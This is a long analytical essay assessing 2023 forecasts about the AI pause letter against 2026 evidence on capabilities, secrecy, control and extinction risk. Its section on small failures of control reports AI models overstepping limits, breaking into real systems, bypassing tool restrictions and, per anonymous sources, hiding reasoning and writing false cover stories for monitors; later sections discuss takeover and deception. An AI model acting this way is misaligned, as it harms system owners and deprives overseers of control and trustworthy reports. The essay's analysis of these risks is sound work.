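The last three entries describe the AI of March 2023, so they are forecasts only in that the Future of Life Institute expected these trends to continue. Continuing trends are easier to predict than dates, so Ng and LeCun took more of a risk by saying how long things would take and what language models could not do.

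### How soon AI became capable

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly object that GPT-4's exam results were weak evidence of its usefulness at real work. The evidence is now much better. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Because the proof was new, exam-taking tricks cannot explain it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

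AI also does a lot of ordinary technical work. According to Willison, Anthropic produces 80 percent of its code with its programming agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of running its models for customers by 20 percent. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, designed a chip. The share of code that AI writes is a rough measure, because a person may still decide what the code should do, but few people would now deny that AI competes with humans at programming.

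However, people or computers can check whether proofs and programs work. AI does less well at open-ended tasks, as Kapoor and colleagues found when expert reviewers rejected its research papers. The pause letter was therefore right about much of intellectual work, but not yet all of it.

Ng forecast that AGI would arrive between about 2053 and 2073. At this point, only its arrival before 2053 could prove him wrong, and Mills writes that even the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Any judgment of his forecast now therefore depends on how fast AI is improving.

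The best evidence on that comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) explains that METR used a score combining the results of many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable answers. The score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, roughly 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed, but stressed that this guess was very uncertain.

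The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its latest forecasts largely on this report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI's own contribution makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's figures give the same answer:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The result surprised even people who expected fast progress. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had estimated a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

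On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be close to AGI, and if it arrives by then, Ng's shortest estimate will have been about 25 years too long.

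The group used several methods. The results look similar, but the methods are not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Other simple methods give dates from 2027 to the middle of 2028. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when the group assumes the 1.7 figure.

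METR's estimate also depends on how one judges the difficulty of the tests. Under other assumptions, it found that progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. At 1.1, the same calculation attributes to AI a speed-up of only 8 percent, which removes much of the reason for the new forecast. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. The forecasts are also rather unstable. In August, the most bullish member of the group saw only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

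Even if Lifland and colleagues are wrong by ten years about when AI will outperform the experts, Ng's forecast of 30 years will still have been far too long. Bengio's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI (2028 to 2043) looks much better, though it may prove slightly late.

### Planning, and what LeCun thinks is missing

In April 2023, LeCun said that language models could only reproduce plans stored in memory. He was talking about systems like GPT-4 and may have been roughly right about those, but he would be wrong about today's models. No model could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there wasn't one. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex, multi-step cyber operations over long periods. A system that does this has to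 choose intermediate goals and try something else when a step fails, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by planning.

LeCun's more careful forecast in the same talk has held up better. He said in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* that human-level intelligence would not come from "simply scaling up" language models, even if developers also trained them on images and other data. Companies have since done more than make the models bigger. Mills describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests, as one of the main causes of the recent improvement. So LeCun was right that developers would need more than scale, but he expected them to replace language models with a new design, and they have instead added reinforcement learning to the existing models.

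He still thinks a new design is necessary. In Seoul in October 2026, he made his exception for programming and mathematics because, he said, sequences in those fields are fairly predictable, while most real-world information is much less so, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). As in 2023, he pointed to the lack of capable robots and fully self-driving cars. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made much the same case against language models in July.

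LeCun's company is instead building "world models", systems meant to learn physical laws and cause and effect so that they can predict what their actions will do.

In late November he supported his view with a calculation, which IT之家 also reported. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. That comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounded up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

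16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has seen about as much raw data as the largest models have read. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures the quantity of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. Much of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a second earlier. People born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence, although they learn about the physical world through touch and hearing. The conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and companies no longer train their best models that way. LeCun noted in 2023 that GPT-4 had learned a little from images.

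He may well be right that current systems understand the physical world poorly. But AGI only has to do intellectual tasks, and filling a dishwasher isn't obviously one. A system also does not need to fill a dishwasher to break into a computer network or do AI research.

The clearest evidence against LeCun would be a language model, improved by further training but not rebuilt around a world model, that learned to clear an unfamiliar dinner table or drive in a strange city with about as much practice as a person needs. A self-driving car that needed millions of miles of practice would not be enough, because his complaint is largely that machines learn inefficiently. If language models replaced the best human AI researchers in 2027, that would also count against him. He could still say that the models lacked something, but they might be able to find it themselves.

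### OpenAI's lead and development in secret

LeCun's forecast about OpenAI has held up well. He thought the company's main advantage was the data it collected from its many users, and that competitors would match its products "within relatively short order". Anthropic is now at least a serious rival. Open-weight models have also come much closer to the leaders than LLaMA was to GPT-4. Kimi K3 was within months of the best public American models when it came out.

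At the same talk, an audience member asked whether a few companies would soon own all the most advanced models because only they could afford the computing power. LeCun said he wasn't concerned about that. Ng was "concerned a little bit", but thought the market looked extremely competitive.

The forecasts were too optimistic. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public, according to more than two dozen sources who told Mills about the companies' internal debates. A comparison between Kimi K3 and the best public models therefore understates how far open models lag behind the frontier. Outsiders cannot say by how much because they cannot test the unreleased models. Some people inside the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with them. If the companies did so, open models could match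 everything on the market and still be far behind the frontier.

Schuhmann and his fellow LAION volunteers expected a slowdown to drive research into secrecy. There was no general slowdown, but much of the secrecy they predicted came anyway. They were right to worry about it, but the result suggests that competition is enough to produce secrecy without a pause.

Some public scrutiny remains. METR questioned Anthropic's staff and published an estimate that made the company's progress look alarming. But METR could do this only because Anthropic gave it access, and readers of the public report cannot check all of its evidence. It is even harder to know whether governments have also made secret advances.

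Mills's account of the secrecy is also awkward for supporters of open release because, according to Mills, the companies have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough for the public. Publishing the weights would make the models available before anyone had solved that problem, so advocates who cite Mills as evidence of secrecy should also take the problem seriously. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said, which should worry both sides.

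### Small failures of control

In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI later said that models it was testing were responsible and that it had deactivated the most capable of them.

Two weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this partly to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. One could therefore argue that the test set-up was at fault, and that a model which attacks a computer during a hacking exercise is carrying out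 the task it was given.

That explanation is incomplete. In its later analysis, Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer to the model Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called its models' behaviour in the incidents misaligned.

In October, Anthropic described less serious but more varied cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the internal use of Claude as well as tests. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had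 found had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House and told each agency involved.

These cases are small, but they show that the pause letter was right about reliable control. A model that breaks its limits in only ten of a million runs is still not under reliable control. The incidents happened even though the companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent them and employ some of the world's leading experts on AI safety.

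The incidents do not amount to loss of control in the sense that worried the signatories, because people could still correct and stop the systems. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Anthropic, in the security incidents Claude kept to the exercise it was trying to solve, did not coordinate with other agents, did not try to hide what it had done, and sometimes tried to stop the task. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it published the transcript it had used in its experiment so that others could build on the analysis.

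Mills gives a darker account of the newest internal models. Sources said that some of these models hide their reasoning entirely or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that tests had shown the models to be difficult or even impossible to contain. These reports concern the models that matter most, but they are weaker evidence than the published incidents because the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the systems.

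These events don't contradict Ng's forecast about escape, which would fail only if an AGI outwitted billions of people. That has not happened. OpenAI was able to deactivate its model, much as Ng would have expected with a closed system. But he said "decades or maybe centuries" partly because he thought AGI was decades away. If AGI comes in the next few years, that reason will no longer hold, and his forecast will rest only on his belief that people would stop a dangerous system.

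### A race without much coordination

The pause letter's description of a race has also held up. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, offering some models to selected partners first, and pausing some training. Anthropic had moved some teams to security work until they met set criteria. But "neither is stopping," according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

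The July statement by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", is further evidence that the companies lack a way to slow down together, because its signatories would hardly have asked for tools already in use. According to Willison, they included Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. The statement is a modest form of coordination between employees of competing companies, but it did not bind their employers.

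The Future of Life Institute was right that competition would keep the labs going, and Ng was right that they would not slow down on request. Their accuracy does not show whether a binding agreement would work, because governments did not impose the moratorium that the letter called for.

### Whether extinction is likely

Some experts have become much more worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The same article has a section on the many people who remain sceptical. Christiano's warning deserves attention, but it is another forecast and does not confirm the earlier ones. It also concerns an AI takeover, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

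Bengio's 2023 formula helps to show what the new evidence changes. Suppose the progress of 2026 persuades the sceptic in the earlier example to raise the chance of affordable superhuman AI from 5 to 50 percent, while the estimates for misuse and misalignment stay at 20 percent each:

| Chance of affordable superhuman AI | Chance that defences hold | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.18% |
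| 50% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.018% |

The evidence on capability raises the estimated risk tenfold, but a more optimistic view of the defences then lowers it a hundredfold. Even the increase to 50 percent requires some caution, because Bengio's first condition was that a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts are about what the leading companies will achieve.

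The incidents should probably raise the estimate for misalignment, since AI agents took harmful actions that nobody had wanted. They are much weaker evidence about the defences. People noticed and ended these intrusions, but the systems involved were not superhuman at everything, and Anthropic's did not try to hide. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. That is plausible, but no superhuman system exists to test it on.

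Humanity's survival since 2023 is weak evidence for Ng's estimate of one in 10 million. Bengio did not expect superhuman AI before about 2028, so he too would have expected humanity to survive to December 2026.

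## Which claims the replies answered

The forecasts show who was right about the future, but not whether the critics were answering what the signatories had claimed. A critic can answer a claim and turn out to be wrong, or make a true prediction about something nobody disputed. The table below grades six of the main replies against the six claims in the two documents. It uses four grades:

- Answers: the reply gives reasons that bear on the claim as written, for or against.
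- Different: it gives reasons, but about a different or weaker claim.
- Claimant: it speaks only of the people who made the claim.
- A dash: it does not address the claim.

| Reply (2023) | 1. AI's abilities | 2. Race and control | 3. Burden of proof | 4. Pause | 5. Oversight | 6. Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Ng's talk | Different | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
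| Ng's letter | – | – | – | – | Different | Answers |
| Lazar, Howard and Narayanan | – | – | Different | Claimant | Claimant | Answers |
| LAION's petition | – | Different | Different | Answers | Different | – |
| Howard's essay on licensing | Answers | Different | Answers | Different | Answers | Different |
| Andreessen's essay | – | Different | Different | – | Answers | Answers |

A reply counts as answering a claim here even if the reason it gives is bad. A dash means the reply didn't answer the claim, which is not necessarily a fault. Ng's letter and the essay by Lazar and colleagues replied only to the extinction statement, and LAION published its petition two months before that statement.

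Claim 6 drew four answers. Claims 1 and 2 drew one each, and Howard, who answered claim 1, mostly agreed with it. Claims 1 and 2 are the pause letter's two factual claims, which evidence could have settled. The critics argued much more about what to do. They may have said little about claim 2 partly because they accepted some of it. Ng, for example, assumed there was a race when he objected that labs and countries were competing too hard to slow down.

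### The contested grades

LeCun argued in the talk that AI was far from human-level intelligence, but the Future of Life Institute had said only that it was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". He even gave writing as an example of something that had turned out to be fairly easy for machines. He and Ng agreed with more of the pause letter on oversight than they seemed to realise. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng offered auditing and public money for research as "constructive proposals", in contrast to the pause, but the letter also asks for an auditing system and public funding of safety research.

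Ng's letter, *Existential Risk?*, barely earns its grade on claim 6, for appealing to the opinion of most researchers and to earlier false alarms. Ng also complained about regulators spending time on "stopping AI from autonomously launching nuclear weapons" when they could be passing laws on privacy, transparency and competition. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement proposes that regulators work on nuclear launches, and the extinction statement mentions nuclear war only as a comparison.

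Lazar and colleagues gave the fullest answer to claim 6, because they asked what makes something a global priority and whether this danger qualifies. They did less well on regulation, writing that industry leaders had "proposed interventions that would further cement their power" without naming the interventions or explaining how they would have that effect. Their demand that sincere executives shut down their data centres tests the executives' sincerity but gives no reason for or against a general halt. They came closest to claim 3, which is about safety, when they asked whether there is "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", but that question is about consent. It resembles the pause letter's complaint that unelected technology leaders were making such decisions.

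One argument in LAION's petition looks like a reply to claim 2. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that access to the training data would let researchers "understand precisely what these models learn and how they function". But the Future of Life Institute had said that even the creators of these systems don't understand them, and the creators already have the data. Open access might help by letting more people work on the problem, but it would not remove the cause. LAION also proposed that its safety laboratories study developments that a "broad scientific consensus" expected to do harm. The laboratories might therefore not have studied a danger that scientists disagreed about, even though such a danger would be a reason not to build a system under the pause letter's standard.

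Howard was replying to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, so it would be unfair to expect him to fully answer the call for a pause. His treatment of claim 2 is a more serious weakness. The white paper had warned of models that might understand their own situation and deceive people. Howard responded that a robot apocalypse is "a striking and engaging idea" that can push people towards anything that makes them feel safer. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. The danger he analysed at length was that people would misuse a very powerful AI that stays under its owner's control.

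Howard also wrote "We have time" and cited a 114-page analysis in which Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. Few forecasters would defend that figure after the progress of 2026.

Andreessen's essay also answers claim 6, though readers may remember it more for its talk of bootleggers and an apocalyptic cult. He argued that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, which is a poor reason but still a reason. He also asked how anyone would know that danger was near. That question puts the burden of proof on the people who warn of danger, and does not address how confident a developer should be that a system is safe.

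### "Evil sentient killer robots"

Ng began the talk with LeCun by listing people's worries about AI. He named fairness, bias and economic disruption, then "the further out speculative worries about AGI, evil sentient killer robots", before introducing the pause letter. He didn't explicitly say that the letter was about such robots, but he had given his audience no other description of the long-term danger.

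The Future of Life Institute wrote in the pause letter that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems that labs were racing to build. A system can fit that description without being evil, having feelings or having a body. The institute did make its concern easier to caricature by calling these systems "digital minds" and asking about nonhuman minds that might "replace us".

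A critic who wanted to refute claim 2 as written would need to show at least some of the following:

- Developers can explain why a model gives the answers it gives.
- They can tell before training what a larger model will be able to do.
- The model keeps to its limits even when users try to get round them, and somebody can stop it if it doesn't.

The critic could also accept the claim but argue that it matters less than it seems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. They could do so because long experience had shown them what it did, so this defence holds only if people can predict what a system will do, even if they don't understand how it works.

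LeCun and Ng did attempt an answer, although it is scattered through the talk. Their best evidence on control was Ng's observation that developers had made existing chatbots much less toxic by training them to follow instructions, though he admitted that the results were "far from perfect". He also wanted companies to release products in a contained way and watch for harm, and he pointed out that governments could have servers shut down. LeCun relied more on his expectation that people would design good objectives for new kinds of AI in the future.

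The open-model advocates did not address whether developers understand their models. LeCun more or less agreed with the Future of Life Institute about prediction. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he answered that harm is "very difficult to identify before it occurs". He also listed "making AI systems controllable" among the problems that reasonable signatories were right to raise.

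By June he was blunter, calling language models such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" in an interview with The Hub (2023). This didn't worry him, because he thought they would never reach human-level intelligence and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. That is a proper answer to the fear of losing control, but he also came close to conceding claim 2, since the labs were racing to build bigger versions of the models he considered unsafe.

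### The Munk Debate

After that interview, LeCun took part in a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, where he had less freedom to choose what to answer. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued for it against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, took "existential" to include a setback from which civilisation never recovers, so the motion covered more than extinction. It also made no claim about priority, which makes it easier to defend than claim 6.

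Griffiths had interviewed all four speakers beforehand for The Hub, and they set out their cases there:

- Tegmark described three routes to disaster. The first two were an AI with the wrong goal and a person with bad intentions. In the third, companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until people are neither in control nor needed.
- Bengio repeated his warning that somebody would misuse or misdirect very powerful AI once it was easy to obtain. He thought work on the problem should start whether such AI was three years away or thirty.
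- LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. Engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people and test them in isolation. If they could not make human-level AI safe, "we're just not going to build it".
- Mitchell said that AI systems have no desires and that people project human qualities onto them. She found misuse the only plausible danger, and thought society had too many layers of protection for it to threaten everyone.

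Mitchell also challenged newspaper reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She found that GPT-4 had no access to the web and that a person had suggested TaskRabbit and typed everything in. The Future of Life Institute had used the same story in its FAQ but worded it more carefully, saying that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" the worker. Her correction weakens the story as evidence that GPT-4 could act on its own, but not as evidence that it could produce a useful lie.

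On some questions the two sides did answer each other. LeCun expected people to abandon AI that proved too dangerous, as they had abandoned plans in the 1950s for nuclear-powered cars and rockets. Tegmark's interview answers this directly. He said researchers had advised for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet, teaching it to write code or teaching it to manipulate people, and companies had done all three under commercial pressure. Both men's examples are evidence about whether people would abandon dangerous AI, though they don't settle the question.

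LeCun also responded to concerns about misuse. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a summary by a self-described "heavily biased" supporter of the motion, gives his position as that good people will have better AI than bad people. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes (2023) objected that good people can use AI for defence only if somebody has learned how to make powerful AI safe. Von Wendt also reports that LeCun likened the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark thought the risk from AI was above 10 percent, and Mitchell declined to give a number.

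On other questions they did not answer each other's claims. LeCun said that AI posed no existential threat because engineers would deal with the danger, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. Residents may reasonably consider fire a small danger because the fire department is good at its job, but the head of the department thinks about it constantly.

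All four speakers also argued about when dangerous AI would arrive, although the motion gave no date. This hid a large disagreement within the team opposing the motion. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, much as Bengio did. Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future, and *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) quotes her dismissal of "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". A listener could therefore reject the motion because AI would be powerful but obedient, or because it would stay weak, without noticing that these reasons assume opposite forecasts.

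Mitchell also argued that talk of existential threats distracts people from bias and misinformation, but that doesn't bear on whether the threat exists. Byrnes, who put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years above 10 percent, said that all the speakers kept confusing the size of the problem with what governments should do about it. He mildly opposed a ban on large training runs.

The motion's supporters also missed chances. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. His three routes are at best an outline of a mechanism. Mitchell also said that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to know what people really wanted. One reader of von Wendt's summary gave the obvious reply that it might know and not care. Bengio made that argument in his FAQ the same month, but apparently not on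 stage.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system then broke down, and the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first reported a result of 61 percent to 39, then corrected it to 64 to 36. The side that gains support wins a Munk Debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

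A three-point swing means very little here. Von Wendt did not know how many people had replied to the email. With 500 replies, the margin of error would be about four points even if respondents were typical of the audience. Many more than 3 percent of the audience could also have changed their opinions, in both directions, and still produced a net change of three points, although Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3 percent had done so.

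### Do experts know each other's arguments?

So many missed exchanges might mean that the sceptics did not properly know the arguments they were rejecting. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this among AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds of the participants were academics, about 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

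Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea behind Russell's coffee robot) or knew only the name, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but his results contradict this. Even the AI alignment problem was unknown, or known only by name, to a third of the participants.

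People who knew these concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field described two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. He suggested that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

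The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risk, so even ten of them in the sample of 111 could produce part of the correlation. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part.

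Field's survey also included an experiment that counts against his explanation. He gave participants one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on the alignment problem and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, and he found no statistically significant difference between the texts' effects. A few minutes' reading is a weak intervention, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect a clear explanation to change opinions a little more.

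Most participants didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed with the idea behind it, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. While 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

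Ng's 2023 letter, with "I Don't Get It!" in its title, fits Field's explanation quite well, but LeCun doesn't, because he had argued with Russell about instrumental convergence four years earlier. The more worried participants in Field's survey, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

### Did the signatories answer their critics?

The critics' best objections were that a pause or licences would concentrate power, that nobody could enforce a pause, and that restrictions would damage open research. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ, published two days after the press reported the pause letter, answers none of them properly.

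On power, the institute listed "the concentration of economic power" among the harms of existing AI. The critics had complained that the remedy would concentrate power further, so by the table's standards the institute answered a different claim. On enforcement, it admitted that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but its computation threshold included no inspectors and no penalty for labs that refused to comply. On research, it correctly said that the pause would not stop AI research in general, but it didn't discuss the release of model weights.

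The institute also changed the subject when it answered people who thought AGI was hype. It told them "That's OK" and cited harms that didn't depend on AGI, such as the drug-design system that had proposed chemical weapons. Those harms are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they give a sceptic no reason to expect AGI.

Bengio and Hendrycks did much better. Both addressed concentrated power directly, and Bengio admitted that his restrictions would slow useful research. Howard's warning that a licensing board might itself become too powerful came after Bengio's two posts, so Bengio could not have answered it in them.

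The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad that the pause letter existed, conceded more than the institute did. His *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) sorts the objections into reasonable and unreasonable ones. The reasonable ones include the worry that government enforcement would require "extreme dystopian nightmares" and "lock in current winners". He had no idea how to avoid this. He argued that the first six months would not cause such harm, because no government would be enforcing the pause. But the letter, which he reproduced in full, calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't act quickly, so the worry applies to the letter's own proposal.

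Some supporters of the warnings also talked about their critics instead of answering their arguments. Tegmark told The Hub that he had not expected so much "denialism", and compared it to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet. Under the transcript of LeCun and Ng's talk, one commenter wrote that people who put AGI decades away were trying to "seem like sober experts" and didn't believe what they said. The commenter gave no more evidence for these hidden motives than most people who made similar charges against Altman or Amodei.

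### Two kinds of danger in one letter

The Future of Life Institute also made its letter hard to answer by asking, in one paragraph, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. Mowshowitz objected that the first two are "fundamentally different" from the others and need different responses. He was confident that the institute had mixed them on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare for both kinds of risk.

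Kapoor and Narayanan replied about disinformation and jobs, both of which the institute had asked about, so it would have been unfair for a supporter to tell them they had missed the point about extinction. Raising these dangers alongside extinction may have helped to attract signatures, since many people signed because of present harms, but it also let critics reply to whichever danger they found least convincing.

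It was more effective against claim 3. The institute wanted developers to be confident that a system's effects would be positive before they built it. If those effects include effects on jobs and propaganda, hardly any important technology could pass, and Mowshowitz feared that the rule would come close to a ban. He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish risk assessments before releasing it. Certainty is a stricter standard than confidence, but his version covers only one danger, so critics would at least have known what to dispute.

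The Center for AI Safety avoided this problem by naming only extinction, but it didn't say how AI might cause it, so critics had to guess. Lazar and colleagues called risk from AI "an ambiguous phrase" and guessed that it meant an autonomous rogue agent, which left out half of what Bengio feared.
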